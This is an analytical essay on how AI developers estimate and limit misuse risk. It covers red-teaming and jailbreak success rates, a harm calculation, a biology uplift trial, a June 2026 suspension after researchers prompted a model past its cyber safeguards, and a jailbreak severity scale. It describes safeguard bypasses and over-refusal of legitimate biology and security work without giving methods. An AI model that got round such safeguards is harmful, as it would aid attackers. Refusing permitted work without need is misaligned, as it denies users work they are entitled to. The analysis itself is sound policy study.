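The developer first pays red-teamers to get answers to a set of harmful requests. It bans their accounts when it catches them, as it would ban real attackers, and records how much effort each answer takes. It then puts the results into an "uplift model", which estimates how many attackers would give up or run out of time, and how often the rest would succeed. The developer combines these estimates with the number of attempts and the damage from each success to calculate the expected harm, which it compares with a limit it set beforehand. The red-teaming continues after release. If the effort needed to get past the safeguards falls, the estimated risk rises, and the developer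 is supposed to respond before the risk reaches the limit.

A simplified version of the calculation is

harm prevented per year = N × u × D × (1 − f)

where N is the number of people who attempt an attack each year, u is how much an unguarded model raises each one's chance of success, D is the harm from a successful attack, and f is the share of attackers who get past the safeguards.

Anthropic's 2025 tests give a rough value for f. In a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four got through all eight. Those four needed 50 hours on average, and none took less than about 33. If real attackers did equally well, f would be 4/339, or 1.2%. Suppose that 20 people a year attempt an attack, that an unguarded model raises each one's chance of success by half a percentage point, and that a success kills 10,000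 people. Without safeguards, the model would add 20 × 0.005 × 10,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year. With safeguards it would add about 12, so the safeguards would prevent about 988.

The weakest inputs are N, u and D. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the estimate of 12 deaths could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 12,000. The 98.8% reduction doesn't depend on these inputs, so red-teaming is far better evidence of how much safeguards reduce the risk than of how low the remaining risk is, and the decision to release depends on the remaining risk being low.

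The estimate of f is also uncertain. The red-teamers were told whether their answers were correct, which a real attacker would not be, but a state programme could spend far more than 50 hours. The calculation assumes that each attacker has to find a jailbreak alone. If a universal jailbreak were public for one day in ten, which is within the limit Anthropic predicted in 2025, and every attacker used it on those days, the average f would rise to about 11%, and expected deaths would rise from 12 to about 111.

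In 2025, Anthropic wrote that nobody could base an estimate of the risk on solid real-world statistics, so it asked only whether its safeguards put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely attacks. It also said that its policy should not be read as requiring measures whose costs were out of proportion to their benefits. This approach is more honest than making up a death toll. But nobody can measure a "significant obstacle" against thousands of blocked biology questions, so it is hard to tell when the costs have become disproportionate.

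### How much help do models give?

Of the uncertain inputs, u is the easiest to study. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks modelled the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

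The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on novices, but it can't rule out a moderate one because only about nine people finished the core tasks. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13%, a trial of this size would probably have missed the difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI could have lowered the chance of success, left it unchanged or raised it substantially.

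In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". This doesn't necessarily contradict the trial, because the two findings concern different models and largely different people. The novices used models from mid-2025, about a year older than Fable. Anthropic was also worried about sophisticated actors, including state weapons programmes, and reported that Fable could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. A trained team might gain a great deal from an excellent design that would be of little use to a novice who keeps contaminating cell cultures.

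The evidence for Anthropic's judgement is weaker in one respect, because it comes from the company's own capability assessments, while Hong and colleagues measured what people managed to do. But a trial of Fable might not have helped with the June decision. In February, Anthropic described the results of a laboratory trial it had supported as ambiguous, and complained that stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

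### The decision of June 2026

In cybersecurity, a developer can test much faster whether a model adds anything, by giving the same task to weaker models. That comparison became important after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

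The order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Even a business with only American staff could have software stop working. In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm advised companies to look for every tool that might call the models indirectly.

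Anthropic said at the time that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Officials cited national security, specifically the risk that someone could bypass the safeguards on Fable's hacking abilities. There is a reasonable case for acting on that concern, because only safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release. Outsiders had bypassed some of those safeguards within three days, and officials could not immediately know whether the same method would unlock more. Nobody could take back an exploit once an attacker had it, whereas officials could lift a suspension later.

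If losing Fable cost its users $10 million a day, for example, the 19 days until access returned would have cost them $190 million. That would be worth paying to remove a 1% chance of an attack that would do $19 billion in damage. But limiting the order to foreign nationals was an odd way to reduce that chance, since an American criminal could have used the same method.

Anthropic argued that the method gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could also find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. Anthropic therefore described the bypass as a borderline case that exposed only routine defensive work. If that is right, the marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic ran these tests itself, although it reviewed the evidence with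 Amazon and the government.

Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes the new safeguards as a response to the government's concerns.

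Blocking a request that any rival model would answer makes little sense under the threshold rule. Fable passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws, so an attacker might still get the answer unless Opus's own safeguards stop it. The new classifier may also stop more dangerous variations of the method. But its clearest benefit seems to have been that users got Fable back, though it also interrupts programmers more often.

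### Scoring a jailbreak

The trouble in June arose partly because Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic and other companies have been drafting a shared scale that would score each jailbreak on four criteria. The last column applies the draft scale to Amazon's method, as Anthropic describes it.

| Criterion | Low score | High score | Amazon's method |
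|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Greatly speeds up even experts | Very low |
| Breadth | Works for a narrow set of targets | Works for many kinds of attack | Apparently low |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | Not public |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge | Widely known and available online | Probably low at first |

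Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets. The other two criteria describe how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm.

The draft that Anthropic published in June doesn't include a method for combining the scores, and the choice of method can change the result a lot. For example, a jailbreak might be easy to use, widely posted and effective for many tasks, but give people nothing they couldn't get from a free model. On a scale from 0 to 10, it might score 0 for what it adds beyond a free model and 9 on each of the other three measures. The average would be nearly 7, even though the jailbreak is harmless. Multiplying the scores would give 0, which is closer to the truth.

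A shared scale might have shortened the suspension, because both sides would have known which tests to run. It would not have settled everything in June, because the scores depend on tests that take time and the government had to act before it had them. Another weakness is that the capability score, like other comparisons with competitors, falls whenever a rival releases a stronger model, even if attackers are becoming more dangerous.

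### Delay, block broadly or monitor

A developer whose safeguards aren't ready can delay the model, release it with broad blocks and narrow them later, or release it with light safeguards and watch for misuse. The best choice depends on the model's value and the harm it would do. Suppose the model is worth $100 million a week to its users and, without safeguards, would do R million dollars of expected harm a week. Suppose also that broad blocks remove 10% of the value and 95% of the harm, while light safeguards with monitoring remove none of the value and 60% of the harm.

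| Strategy | Net value per week, in millions of dollars | Best when R is |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0 | Above 1,800 |
| Broad blocks, narrowed later | 90 − 0.05R | Between about 29 and 1,800 |
| Light safeguards and monitoring | 100 − 0.4R | Below about 29 |

With these numbers, broad blocks are best across a very wide range of risk levels, which helps explain why Anthropic chose them for biology on Fable. The result depends on the blocks stopping 95% of the harm. If they stopped only half, they would be worse than light safeguards at any level of risk. The calculation also leaves out users who give up on a model in its first week and never learn that the blocks were later narrowed.

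Precautions around OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra delayed the company's research and required extra computing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after AI agents running a security test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays" to the company's research. Monitoring internal training and tests added about 20% to the computing they required.

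OpenAI's framework calls for the company to halt development of Critical models until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI paused some work and continued the rest under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, after the company had judged its safeguards sufficient, and the model came out two days later. Because the rule takes effect only when the developer is sure of the rating, the developer has a lot of discretion while it is still investigating.

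Astra still needed blocks after the delay. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, it refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is also better at avoiding unnecessary refusals. But the company expected the full set of safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wants, including for some work with no obvious link to security. It initially limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this would keep agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix vulnerabilities.

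Monitoring with light safeguards suits harm that builds up slowly, such as fraud, or a weapons project that needs dozens of answers over several months. It is a poor defence when a single answer is enough to cause harm, because the developer finds out too late. OpenAI combines monitoring with blocking by having Astra refuse more kinds of requests from accounts that it considers high-risk. This means fewer blocks for other users, including attackers whose accounts haven't been flagged.

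### Too much caution, or too little?

Critics who think developers are too cautious can point out that the drawbacks of safeguards are certain, while the benefits are mostly guesswork. Fable blocked real biologists every day to prevent a hypothetical attack, and nobody knows the main inputs to the model used to estimate its risk. The best laboratory trial found that AI gave novices no significant help. In June, users lost access to Fable for nearly three weeks over a method that, in Anthropic's tests, produced nothing that weaker models couldn't. Excess caution can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent, if it keeps a defender from fixing a flaw before attackers can download a comparable open-weight model.

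This argument is strong in cybersecurity, where developers can quickly check what weaker models can do and defenders can use the same abilities to fix flaws. It is weaker in biology, because one successful attack could kill a very large number of people, and a trial of how much last year's models helped novices is little evidence of how much this year's could help experts.

Critics who think developers are too careless argue that better evidence will come too late, since each study ends after the next model is out. They can add that companies have relaxed their rules when those rules began to constrain them. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause once it could no longer be sure that its models were below the thresholds, and later gave way on data retention after business customers objected. A developer under commercial pressure will usually find an argument for releasing its model, and the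 executives who make the final decision work for a company that profits from the release.

Anthropic adopted strong protections before it was sure that its models needed them, and its biology blocks on Fable were unpopular with paying customers. Those decisions show that it will accept some losses for safety, but not what it would do if the losses threatened its market position. Outside reviewers could provide a check. Anthropic's current policy requires external review of a risk report if the report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but can't stop a release. Anthropic thinks that third parties should eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.
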